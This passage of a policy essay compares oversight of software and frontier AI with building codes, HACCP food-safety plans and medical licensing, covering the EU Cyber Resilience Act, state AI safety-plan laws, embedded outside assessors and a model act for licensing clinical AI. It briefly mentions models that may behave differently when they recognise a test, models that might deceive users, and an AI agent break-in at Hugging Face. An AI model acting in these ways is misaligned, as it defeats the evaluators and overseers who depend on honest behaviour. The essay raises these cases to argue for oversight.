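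Experience since then supports the rule on programming languages. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 percent, after it shifted new development to memory-safe languages. The number of these flaws also fell. No law required Google to make the change, which suggests that some large companies will adopt a good practice on their own. A code would matter more for companies with less to gain from security.

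### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the closest law in force to a building code for ordinary software. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*, it covers hardware and software that companies offer on the EU market and that connect to another device or a network. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) includes baby monitors, smartwatches and apps among its examples. Medical devices, cars and certified aircraft equipment have separate rules.

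The main duties will apply from December 11, 2027, a date that the law firm Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) still gave in September 2026. The act's essential requirements include the following:

- A product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale.
- Its default settings must be secure, and it must protect data against unauthorized access.
- The manufacturer must keep a list of the software components in it.
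- The manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities and normally provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

Many of these requirements specify a result and leave the method to the manufacturer, as some building rules do. European technical standards will describe methods that manufacturers can follow.

Before selling a product, the manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the requirements. Manufacturers of most products can do this themselves. Browsers, password managers and operating systems are in a stricter class, and their makers generally need an outside assessor unless they follow recognized standards or certification schemes. Firewalls always need an outside assessment. For a few critical products, such as smart cards, the European Commission can require a security certificate.

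Most software companies will therefore inspect their own work and, in effect, issue their own certificates of occupancy. National authorities can later demand the evidence, order corrections or take a product off the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Self-inspection avoids a queue like the one at Britain's Building Safety Regulator, but it gives a careless company more chance to sell a bad product before anyone outside the company checks it. Outside assessors could catch more faults, although manufacturers choose and pay them, as building-product manufacturers did with the certifiers whom the Grenfell Inquiry criticized.

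The reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notice, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's reporting platform is already running (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026).

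The reporting duties also cover older products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports, according to *CRA reporting obligations* by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. But a manufacturer does not have to search its old products for problems.

### Where software differs from a building

Software keeps changing after an inspection. Warden contrasts this with a skyscraper, whose owners agree on a design before construction and make few changes afterward. Yet Grenfell Tower had stood for more than 40 years when a refurbishment made it far more dangerous. Building offices require a new permit for major alterations, and the Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which affects a product's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Ordinary security fixes usually don't count as substantial, so companies can release them quickly. Products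 on sale before December 2027 are exempt from the act's main duties unless someone substantially modifies them afterward.

Small changes to software can do great damage. The update that crashed CrowdStrike customers' computers in 2024 was a data file rather than a new version of the program. The program supplied 20 values for the file's instructions to examine, but one instruction called for a 21st. With no check to stop it, the program read past the end of its list. A missing check also caused Heartbleed. An inspector who came only for major changes would have missed the CrowdStrike file, but automatic checks on every update might have caught the problem. Requiring companies to test each update and release it gradually would probably protect customers better than occasionally inspecting the whole program.

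Warden also points out that software has no site for an inspector to visit and developers can work anywhere in the world. The EU deals with this by regulating sales in its market, wherever the developer is. Warden similarly suggests that governments and other large purchasers demand safer products, because "revenue is local" even if software is global. Both approaches depend on sales, so they do little about free programs that volunteers publish, which are largely exempt from the act. Unlike a badly built apartment block, an insecure computer in another country can also endanger Europeans, and European rules can't protect them from it unless manufacturers sell the same improved products everywhere.

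A harder problem is that engineers know less about what makes software safe than about what makes buildings safe. They can calculate whether a beam will hold, but they have no comparable calculation for most large programs. They know enough to write useful rules against known kinds of security flaw, such as memory errors, but other software failures more often begin with a misunderstanding about what the program should do. An inspector would approve a program that matched a mistaken specification. Unlike hurricanes, attackers can also look for weaknesses that the rules don't cover.

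Builders learned much of what is in today's codes from fires, storms and collapses. Warden wants software engineers to learn from incidents too, through an anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. The EU's new reports could help regulators see which flaws attackers use most, but companies have to submit them under their own names and may fear what regulators will do with them.

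Frontier AI models fit this kind of code less well than ordinary programs do. A code could cover the programs that run a model and protect it from theft. But a model's behavior comes from training, not from instructions an inspector can read, so checking for coding errors would not show whether the model might deceive its users. The EU regulates the risks of the models mainly through a separate law, the AI Act. Learning from accidents is also less safe with these models. A fire or a collapsed dam damages one area, and engineers elsewhere can then improve their rules. But many organizations can use the same AI model at once, so its first serious failure could affect all of them.

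## Food safety: controlling the process and inspecting the plant

Food inspectors cannot see bacteria, and a contaminated hamburger may look and smell like a safe one. Food law therefore regulates how factories work and relies less on checking the finished product. The dangers of frontier AI are also hard to see by inspection, so food could be a closer model for it than construction, where an inspector can see that a steel bar is missing.

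### Why testing the finished food is not enough

A laboratory test uses up the food it examines, so a factory can test only a small part of each batch. If a fraction p of the items is contaminated and the factory tests n items chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one contaminated item is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Zwietering, Jacxsens and colleagues (2016), in *Relevance of microbial finished product testing in food safety management*, give the example of a batch of 100,000 chocolate bars, of which 1,000 contain salmonella. Each bar has a 99 percent chance of being clean, so a factory that tested 60 bars would find no salmonella and approve the batch about 55 percent of the time (0.99^60).

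| Share of items contaminated | Chance that 60 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 74% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

The number of tests needed is roughly three divided by the contamination rate, so rarer contamination takes more tests to find. The formula holds only if the contamination is spread evenly and the laboratory never misses it. But bacteria often cluster in one part of a batch, and samples can be tiny. Peterz, who co-wrote the chocolate example, mentions in slides samples of 300 grams from 30,000 kilograms of food.

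The American space program had the same problem. It would have had to test almost all of its astronauts' food to be statistically sure the food was safe, leaving very little to eat, according to UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute.

Zwietering and colleagues still see a use for these tests. A positive result shows that something has gone wrong, and many results over time help show whether a factory's methods work. But a few negative results provide little information about a particular batch.

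### Seven steps for a beef patty

The method that came out of the space program is called hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. In 1985 the National Academy of Sciences recommended building it into American food regulations, according to Penn State Extension. A federal advisory committee later set out the seven steps, and NACMCF's *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997) applies them to a factory that makes frozen cooked beef patties:

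1. **Analyze the hazards.** Raw beef can carry salmonella and dangerous strains of E. coli.
2. **Find the critical control points.** These are the steps where the factory can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Here the main one is cooking.
3. **Set critical limits.** Every patty must get at least the equivalent of 155°F for 16 seconds. One factory might achieve this with limits on oven temperature, humidity, belt speed and patty thickness, while another measures the patties themselves.
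4. **Monitor.** Workers or instruments record those measurements, continuously if possible.
5. **Correct failures.** If the oven runs too cool, the factory finds out why, holds the affected patties and decides what to do with them.
6. **Verify.** Scientific studies must show that the limits kill the bacteria, and someone must regularly check that workers are following the plan. The committee also recommends a periodic review by an independent authority.
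7. **Keep records.** The plan, the reasons for it and the daily measurements all go on file.

It is hard to determine whether any patty contains live bacteria, so the method relies instead on a temperature reading that takes seconds. A government inspector can also check that reading. *HACCP for Raw Processes* (2008), a training guide for federal inspectors, tells them to take a product's temperature themselves and compare it with the one a plant employee has just recorded.

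The committee warns that if the factory overlooks a hazard while carrying out the first step, the plan will fail however well people follow it.

Raw ground beef is harder to control, because the plant does not cook it. The *HACCP Model for Raw Ground Beef (Raw Non-Intact)*, from the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service, describes a plant that uses beef treated to reduce bacteria and tested for seven strains of E. coli. These measures lower the risk, but the person who cooks the beef still has to remove the rest.

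### From Jack in the Box to the 1996 rule

In late 1992 and early 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain made more than 700 people ill in four western states and killed four children. The hamburgers contained E. coli O157:H7, a strain that can destroy the kidneys. Washington State had recently told restaurants to cook hamburgers to 155°F, but the chain was still following the lower federal guideline of 140°F.

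The beef had come from federally inspected plants, where inspectors examined carcasses by sight, touch and smell, much as they had since Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act in 1906. They could find diseased animals and visible filth, but they could not detect E. coli.

The government's first response was to classify raw ground beef containing E. coli O157:H7 as "adulterated". Michael Taylor, who ran the inspection service, announced this to meat executives in 1994, according to the Consumer Federation of America (CFA, 2015). Companies may not sell adulterated meat, so they could no longer sell contaminated beef and rely on cooks to make it safe.

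In July 1996 the department issued a broader rule that required every meat and poultry plant under federal inspection to write and follow a HACCP plan. Slaughterhouses also had to test for ordinary E. coli as a sign of fecal contamination, while the government tested for salmonella. In a ground beef plant, for example, inspectors took 53 samples over a series of production days, and the plant failed if more than five were positive. Large plants had to have their HACCP plans in place by January 1998, small ones by January 1999 and the smallest by January 2000.

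The salmonella limits soon lost much of their force. Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground meat from other firms' slaughterhouses, failed three rounds of tests, and the department tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the tests were not sufficient grounds, because the salmonella might have arrived in the meat and so did not prove that the plant itself was unsanitary. Regulators could still stop a plant whose practices broke the rules, but no longer just for failing salmonella tests.

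### What the rule did, and what it cost

Contamination fell after the rule took effect. In the government's tests, 7.5 percent of ground beef samples contained salmonella before the rule, 3.3 percent in 2000 and 1.1 percent in 2005. For whole chickens the rate fell from 20 percent to about 9 percent in 2000, but rose to 16 percent by 2005. It fell again after the department announced in 2006 that it would start publishing individual plants' results. The inspectors did not choose plants at random, so these figures are only a rough guide to the whole industry.

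The effect on illness is harder to establish. The rule covered the whole country, so there is no region without it to use as a comparison, and the main national system for tracking foodborne infections began only in 1996. Its data show 42 percent fewer E. coli O157 infections in 2004 than in 1996–98, but only 8 percent fewer salmonella infections. Many people catch salmonella from eggs, vegetables or animals, which the meat rule did not cover. Companies were also making their own changes. Jack in the Box, facing hundreds of lawsuits, had adopted a HACCP system before the government required one.

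The best estimate probably comes from Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, analysts at the inspection service, who modeled salmonella from chicken in 2012. They estimated that the fall in contamination between 1995 and 2000 prevented about 190,000 illnesses a year, with a plausible range from 37,000 to 500,000. They found no statistically significant further improvement by 2007. Their model can't show how much of the fall in contamination was due to the rule.

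Government economists surveyed the plants and found that compliance cost them about $380 million a year between 1996 and 2000, plus $570 million in one-time investments. This was well above the department's forecast, and the smallest plants paid the most per pound of meat. If the investments are spread over ten years, the total is about $590 million a year in 2013 dollars. The department later estimated that an average salmonella case costs about $3,600 in the same dollars, most of it from the few cases that end in death. At that rate, preventing 190,000 illnesses a year is worth about $680 million, slightly more than the rule cost. At the low end of the range, the benefit is only $130 million a year. These figures leave out any reduction in E. coli and other infections, so the rule was probably worth its cost.

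The evidence from food safety therefore moderately supports the fourth premise, that advance oversight has improved safety at a bearable cost. It is weaker than the evidence for Florida's building code, where economists could compare older houses with newer ones.

### An audit that missed the danger and inspectors who recorded it

In 2008 and 2009, salmonella in peanut products from the Peanut Corporation of America made 714 people in 46 states ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. The company's plant in Blakely, Georgia, had a leaking roof and signs of rodents, but a private auditor had rated it "superior" in 2008. The company paid for the audit and knew when it would take place. The auditor was an expert on fresh produce and did not know that peanuts readily carry salmonella, so the audit failed at the first step of HACCP, which is to identify the hazards.

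State inspectors, working for the federal government, had also visited and found only minor problems. They did not see the company's own laboratory results, which had repeatedly shown salmonella. The company retested some of the lots that had tested positive and shipped them when the second result was negative. If one item in 100 is contaminated, a second round of 60 tests will still come back clean more than half the time, so a negative retest is a poor reason to ignore a positive result. In other cases the company falsified the certificates it sent to customers. Its chief executive, Stewart Parnell, was sentenced to 28 years in prison in 2015.

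Some customers relied on the audit. Nestlé inspected the company's plants itself in 2002 and 2006 and refused to buy both times. It had more reason to find problems than an auditor paid by the seller. After the outbreak, Congress passed the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, which required hazard plans at most other food factories, gave the Food and Drug Administration more access to their records and let it order recalls.

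In 2024, liverwurst from the Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, caused a listeria outbreak that put 60 people in the hospital and killed ten. Government inspectors had recorded 69 violations there in the year before the plant closed, including mold, insects, and meat residue on equipment. A federal review in 2022 had already found serious deficiencies. But the government let production continue until July 31, 2024, after people had died, and the public learned of the violations only when journalists asked for the records.

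The Jarratt plant had a written plan, inspectors and a legal way to stop production, but no threshold at which repeated violations would automatically shut it down. Each fault was corrected, and the next inspection found others. An oversight system for software could fail in the same way if its inspectors treated every incident as a separate bug.

### Written plans for software and AI

Coglianese and Lazer argue that rules of this type suit industries where the government cannot easily measure the result and companies differ too much for one method to work for all of them. Much of the software industry meets both conditions.

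Ordinary software already has something like a HACCP plan. The Secure Software Development Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST, tells companies to prepare their staff and tools, protect their code from tampering, check it for flaws before release, and respond to flaws found later. In 2022 the White House began requiring companies that sold software to federal agencies to attest that they followed such practices, but it dropped the uniform requirement in January 2026.

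Some software hazards have clear control points. A security company could decide that no update goes to all customers until it has run on 1,000 test machines without a crash. If a machine crashes, the company holds the update, finds the cause and records what it did. An inspector could check those records without understanding every line of the program. This kind of test might well have stopped the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024.

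Developers of frontier AI have so far relied heavily on testing the finished model, and the same arithmetic applies as for the chocolate bars. It takes about three million tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding a failure that happens once in a million conversations. Unlike food companies' tests, these are cheap and don't use up the product. But the test conversations must resemble real ones, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, a problem that testing for salmonella doesn't have.

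The danger may also arise before a model is finished, which is an argument for process control. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version could not have caught the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures (such as whether its monitoring covers every use) as much as on the model, which is another argument for process control.

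Three states now require written safety plans from the largest AI developers. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and also requires companies to report incidents and protects employees who expose problems, according to Center Forward (2026). The law covers "catastrophic risk", which means serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also requires outside audits from 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* by Engine, a group that represents startups. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar ones.

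American states are converging on published safety plans, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. One reason is that, after the fight over an earlier California bill, SB 1047, state legislators put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

These laws reproduce some steps of HACCP better than others. A developer must identify catastrophic hazards, describe its controls and report serious incidents. But it largely chooses its own limits, and California's law does not require an official to judge whether they are strict enough before a release. Fortune (2026) reports that the Illinois auditor will review whether developers comply with their own policies. A company with an undemanding policy could pass the audit easily. A meat plant also writes its own plan, but it must have scientific support for its limits, and an inspector can reject a plan that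 would leave the meat unsafe.

It is also harder to tell whether an AI company has crossed a limit than whether an oven has reached the required temperature. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR had extensive access to private data and still could not settle the question.

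### Assessors inside AI companies

Plans are only useful if someone checks them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give outside assessors continuing access much like an employee's. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes him comparing this to the supervisors who work inside banks. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work on those terms. The six assessors have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools.

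On November 5, METR published its first large report under this kind of access, on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusions and a description of what is missing, but cannot check much of the reasoning.

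OpenAI's program is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, names METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its six-week pilot is not comparable to such access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

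Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people spent four months inside OpenAI, with a right to explain publicly what limited their work. But under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

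| Who checks | Who pays | Who may publish | Who can stop production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal meat inspector | Taxpayers, though plants pay for overtime | The government | The government |
| Private food auditor | Often the plant | Often nobody, since the report belongs to the client | Nobody, though customers can stop buying |
| METR at Anthropic | No fee, but Anthropic supplies free use of its AI | METR, after redactions by Anthropic | Anthropic |
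| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Transluce, after any redactions, and only about released models | OpenAI |

METR and Transluce took no fee, so on payment they compare well with the auditor of the peanut plant. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Gyges argues that METR's staff are too close socially to people at AI companies to meet the standards of independence that apply to accountants. Gyges also notes that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has there. Bank supervisors are in a different position because they work for a government that can restrict what a bank does.

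The assessors' right to publish makes their work more useful than a private food audit whose report stays with the client. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may say whether it considers a redaction justified. OpenAI's limits on publication matter most for unreleased models. If Transluce found a danger in a model like the experimental one behind the Hugging Face break-in, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it could not publish the result.

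OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense for a danger that users could avoid if they knew about it. When food is contaminated, health officials warn people quickly so that they can throw it away.

None of the AI assessors can stop a company from training or releasing a model. The government could stop production at Boar's Head, but did so too late. An AI assessor who found something equally alarming could only tell the company, and the public where the agreement allows, and would have to rely on one of them to act.

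### Is a sandwich more regulated than AI?

Max Tegmark's remark that AI is "less regulated than sandwiches" has become a common slogan among people who want stricter rules. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, made the same comparison in a 2025 TED talk.

The slogan is right about the power to stop a sale. A health inspector can close a dirty kitchen the same day, but no American statute requires a frontier developer to pass an inspection before releasing a model. The difference matters more because an AI model may have hundreds of millions of users, while a bad sandwich usually harms a few people.

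The slogan is less accurate when taken literally. AI developers must follow consumer protection law and face lawsuits over injuries, and California requires large developers to publish safety plans. Some sandwich makers are also rarely inspected. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2005 that the Department of Agriculture inspected makers of packaged open-faced meat sandwiches every day, while the Food and Drug Administration inspected makers of packaged meat sandwiches with two slices of bread about once every five years.

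The slogan is also misleading about what food inspectors do. They approve a kitchen and its practices, and the owner can then add a new sandwich to the menu without asking anyone. Tegmark uses the comparison to argue for an "FDA for AI" that would approve each product. The comparison better supports licensing and inspecting AI companies, and letting regulators close any company that ignores its own safety plan.

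Inspectors would still need to know what to look for. A food inspector who finds sliced ham at 50°F can order the shop to throw it out, because the national model food code sets a limit of 41°F and microbiologists know how fast bacteria grow above it. AI researchers have tests for deception and other dangerous behavior, but they have not agreed on a comparable limit.

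## Licenses to practice medicine, for doctors and for AI

A medical license covers a person rather than a kitchen or a factory, because many of a doctor's decisions depend on the patient and would be hard to write into a plan.

### What a doctor's license does

Each US state licenses its own doctors. Applicants must have a medical degree, pass a three-part national examination and complete at least a year of supervised hospital training, or longer in some states. Practicing without a license is a crime.

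The law also sets each profession's scope of practice, the work its members may do. A doctor's scope is so wide that a licensed dermatologist could legally perform brain surgery. Hospitals prevent this by deciding which procedures each doctor may perform there. Other professions have narrower scopes, though in more than half of the states a nurse practitioner (a nurse with advanced training) may diagnose patients and prescribe drugs without a doctor's supervision.

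A state medical board, usually made up mostly of doctors, enforces the rules. It investigates complaints and can fine doctors, order retraining, or suspend or revoke a license, according to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute (Penn LDI). An accused doctor can normally have a hearing and may have to explain what happened. Revocation can end a career that took more than a decade to build, so the threat of it may make even doctors who don't expect their patients to sue more careful.

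### Does licensing make people safer?

The best evidence that licensing can make care safer comes from childbirth a century ago. In 1900 midwives attended about half of American births, and many had no formal training. Over the next four decades, states and cities began licensing them at different times. In *Occupational Licensing and Consumer Welfare*, D. Mark Anderson, Ryan Brown, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees (2020) used this variation to compare places with and without a licensing law. They found that requiring a license cut deaths among mothers by about 7 percent. Roughly seven mothers died per 1,000 births at the time, so this would have prevented about one death per 2,000 births. The evidence on infant deaths was weaker. Places that licensed midwives may also have been improving public health in other ways, and the comparison can't entirely rule out that these affected the results.

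*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson, 2020) found a different result for home repairs, using data from a website where customers hire people such as plumbers and painters. The site showed that a worker had a license only after verifying it, so the researchers could see whether customers' choices changed at that moment. The choices hardly changed, and customers cared much more about reviews and prices. States and occupations with stricter licensing had less competition and higher prices than those with looser rules, but not better reviews or more customers returning to the site.

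Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied many occupations that some states license more than others. They estimated that licensing raised wages by 15 percent and cut employment by 29 percent. Customers seemed to value licensed workers' services more, but this offset only about 80 percent of the increase in prices. Workers also had to pay for training, and their higher wages covered only part of the cost. Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and customers gained from an occupation by about 12 percent.

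These results can all be true. An untrained midwife could kill a patient by failing to wash her hands, and handwashing was easy to teach but hard for a patient to judge. A customer can see whether a painter did a good job and tell others in a review. But a review written the next day won't mention wiring that starts a fire five years later, so satisfied customers are weak evidence of safety. Kleiner and Soltas's estimate applies only to occupations that states treat differently, and every state licenses doctors. It also relies on what customers will pay, which leaves out dangers they don't know about and harm to other people.

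Because no state lets unlicensed doctors practice, researchers can't compare them with licensed ones, but they can test whether the examinations measure anything useful. Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied heart patients treated in Pennsylvania hospitals by doctors who had trained abroad. A score 20 points higher on one part of the national examination was associated with a risk of death about 4 percent lower. Gray and colleagues (2024) studied the examination that certifies specialists in internal medicine and found that hospital patients were 8 percent less likely to die within a week if their doctor had scored in the top quarter rather than the bottom quarter. Ratings by the doctors' supervisors during training did not predict deaths. All these doctors had licenses, so the results don't show how many lives the pass mark saves, but the examinations seem to detect differences that matter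 to patients.

Evidence on scope of practice is more divided. In *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), David Chan and Yiqun Chen compared doctors with nurse practitioners in the emergency departments of veterans' hospitals. The nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11 percent longer and had 20 percent more preventable hospital admissions. But a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be better than a randomly chosen doctor 38 percent of the time. Kleiner and other colleagues (2016) found that letting nurse practitioners work more independently lowered the price of a child's routine checkup by 3 to 16 percent, with no detectable effect on infant deaths. The right scope seems to depend on the task, and a checkup is much easier than an emergency.

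### Boards that discipline too little

Licensing protects patients less if incompetent doctors keep their licenses. In 2011 the consumer group Public Citizen looked at 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or revoked their right to work there. State boards had taken no action against 55 percent of them. The hospitals had already examined these doctors and found a serious problem, so caution about unproven complaints is unlikely to explain the boards' inaction.

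Malpractice payments support the same conclusion. Studdert and colleagues (2016) found that 1 percent of doctors accounted for 32 percent of paid claims over ten years. In a later study, they found that more than 90 percent of doctors with five or more paid claims were still practicing. A payment doesn't prove negligence, and surgeons face more claims than most other doctors, but five payments should at least prompt a board to investigate.

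Medical boards depend heavily on others to report problems. The Dallas neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch operated on 37 patients between 2011 and 2013 and injured 33 of them, two of whom died, according to a ProPublica investigation. One hospital let him resign and did not report him to the national database that other hospitals check, so he found work elsewhere. The Texas Medical Board suspended him in June 2013, many months after other surgeons began complaining.

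Boards can be quicker to act against outsiders. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, ordered non-dentists who charged less than dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law. Milton Friedman expected boards to behave this way when he argued for certification instead of licensing. People who want to license AI in medicine are copying a system with a sensible entry test and an unreliable way of removing practitioners who turn out to be dangerous.

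### Why license the software?

The academic case for licensing AI starts from the range of tasks a modern model can do. Penn LDI's *U.S. AI Boom Could Cause Health Care Costs to Soar* notes that the federal system for medical devices suits a program that reads one kind of scan, because testers can measure it on a limited set of tasks. A generative model can interpret laboratory results, set doses and advise patients on managing a disease, which makes it more like a human practitioner than a device. The case is more urgent because the shortage of doctors creates demand for AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case, according to *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), an article in the medical journal JAMA.

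Under the scheme Penn LDI sets out, a licensed AI would take updated tests in each area of competence every year, and a board would review its patients' outcomes. Hospitals would decide which licensed tasks the AI could do on their premises, much as they already limit what each surgeon may do, and could switch it off if it fell below their standards.

The researcher Alon Bergman and his co-authors, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter, think licensing matters most for AI systems that set their own goals and carry out plans without supervision, according to Penn LDI. They want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department. A national office makes more sense for AI than for doctors because the same model can treat patients in every state, and 50 state boards would otherwise repeat the same tests.

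An examination may reveal less about an AI than about a doctor. A doctor who can calculate the dose of a rare drug has almost certainly learned to notice when a patient is confused or is describing somebody else's symptoms. Examiners don't need to test this because doctors have already shown it during years of supervised work. An AI can calculate the dose correctly and still miss these more basic problems. Doctors with good scores tend to have fewer patients die, but those doctors have all had the same kind of training, and the relationship may not hold for software.

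### The Cicero Institute's model act

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a bill for state legislatures that would license AI as a new type of health care provider. It posted version 2.1 on September 25, 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay on a physician's website. Idaho and Iowa legislators introduced earlier versions that year, but neither state passed one. ALEC, a conservative association of state legislators, has a draft of the same bill on its website, titled *Clinical AI Services Act*.

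The license would go to a company and permit services up to "fully autonomous" AI, which could diagnose, prescribe and treat without a human reviewing each case. Version 2.0 of *The AI Clinical Services Act* (Cicero Institute, 2026), published in August, excludes controlled substances such as opioids. It exempts AI that only gives information, and most AI that advises on conditions that are neither critical nor urgent.

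A new company would first get a provisional license, normally for two years. During that time the state could limit where the AI worked, how many patients it had and which conditions it treated, or require doctors to review a set number of its decisions. But under the August text, the limits on place and patient numbers would not apply to patients who consent and whose doctor confirms that they have a high need. This includes people who have a severe illness, have several chronic conditions or can't see a suitable clinician soon enough. The exemption would help those with no alternative, but it would weaken the main protection of a trial period, because the sickest patients could use an AI before the state had finished testing it on a small group.

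The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application. If it missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional license after swearing that it met the minimum requirements for safety, insurance and reporting. In the August version, this automatic license lasts until the state decides, up to 90 days. A building doesn't open automatically because the inspector is late, even though long delays do damage, as they have at Britain's Building Safety Regulator. Under Cicero's rule, patients would bear the risk if the agency had too few staff, and a company with a complicated system would benefit from being hard to assess.

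To earn a full license, the AI would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same specialty. Courts use a similar comparison to decide whether a doctor was negligent. This standard may be too strict for a patient with no doctor nearby, whose realistic alternative is no care at all. A good average can also hide a serious weakness. An AI could make fewer mistakes than doctors overall but always miss one dangerous drug interaction. Doctors would not all miss it, and a pharmacist or colleague might correct those who did. The act allows but does not require regulators to test performance separately for different groups of patients.

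Companies in the trial period would owe only capped damages for pain, suffering and other non-economic harm, unless they were grossly negligent, reckless or guilty of willful misconduct. Patients could still recover medical bills and lost wages in full. Many states already cap such damages for human doctors. Such a cap hurts children and retired people most, because they have few lost wages to claim. Researchers disagree about whether caps make doctors less careful. Zabinski and Black (2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after five states adopted caps, while Frakes and Jena (2016) found little effect.

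The required insurance could be a bigger problem. The August text gives $1 million per incident and $3 million in total as an example, and regulators must consider how many patients the AI sees. A total of $3 million works out to $1,500 per patient for a doctor with 2,000 patients, but only $3 per patient for an AI with a million. The same error repeated across many patients could exhaust that policy almost at once, leaving the company unable to pay further damages unless it had large assets of its own.

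Each company offering autonomous care would name a doctor as medical director to oversee its safety procedures. Holding that position would not by itself make the doctor liable for what the AI did, so no individual doctor would automatically be held responsible for a particular decision. A director who ignored clear warnings might still be negligent.

Cicero wants to prevent doctors from blocking competitors, so its act would bar other licensing boards from restricting the use of licensed AI services. Any general rule that materially narrowed what the AI could do would need two-thirds support on a nine-member advisory board, so any four members could block a new safety rule. The governor could dismiss board members at any time. North Carolina's dentists show why Cicero worries about protectionism, but the two-thirds requirement would also make it easier for AI companies to capture their regulator.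 Nonalgorithmic similarly notes that the cap, the voting rule and the insurance provisions favor AI companies' economic interests.

Other parts of the act are stricter than the rules most consumer chatbots face. The act bans advertising during care and gives the AI's operator a duty of loyalty to the patient. Regulators could also compare the AI's referrals with regional averages, and if it sent unusually many patients to an affiliated pharmacy, the operator would have to justify the pattern. Families are already suing OpenAI over medical advice, so the Cicero Institute exaggerates when it argues that patients harmed by unregulated apps have no recourse today. But those families can't count on the company having malpractice insurance.

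### Authorizing a function instead of a provider

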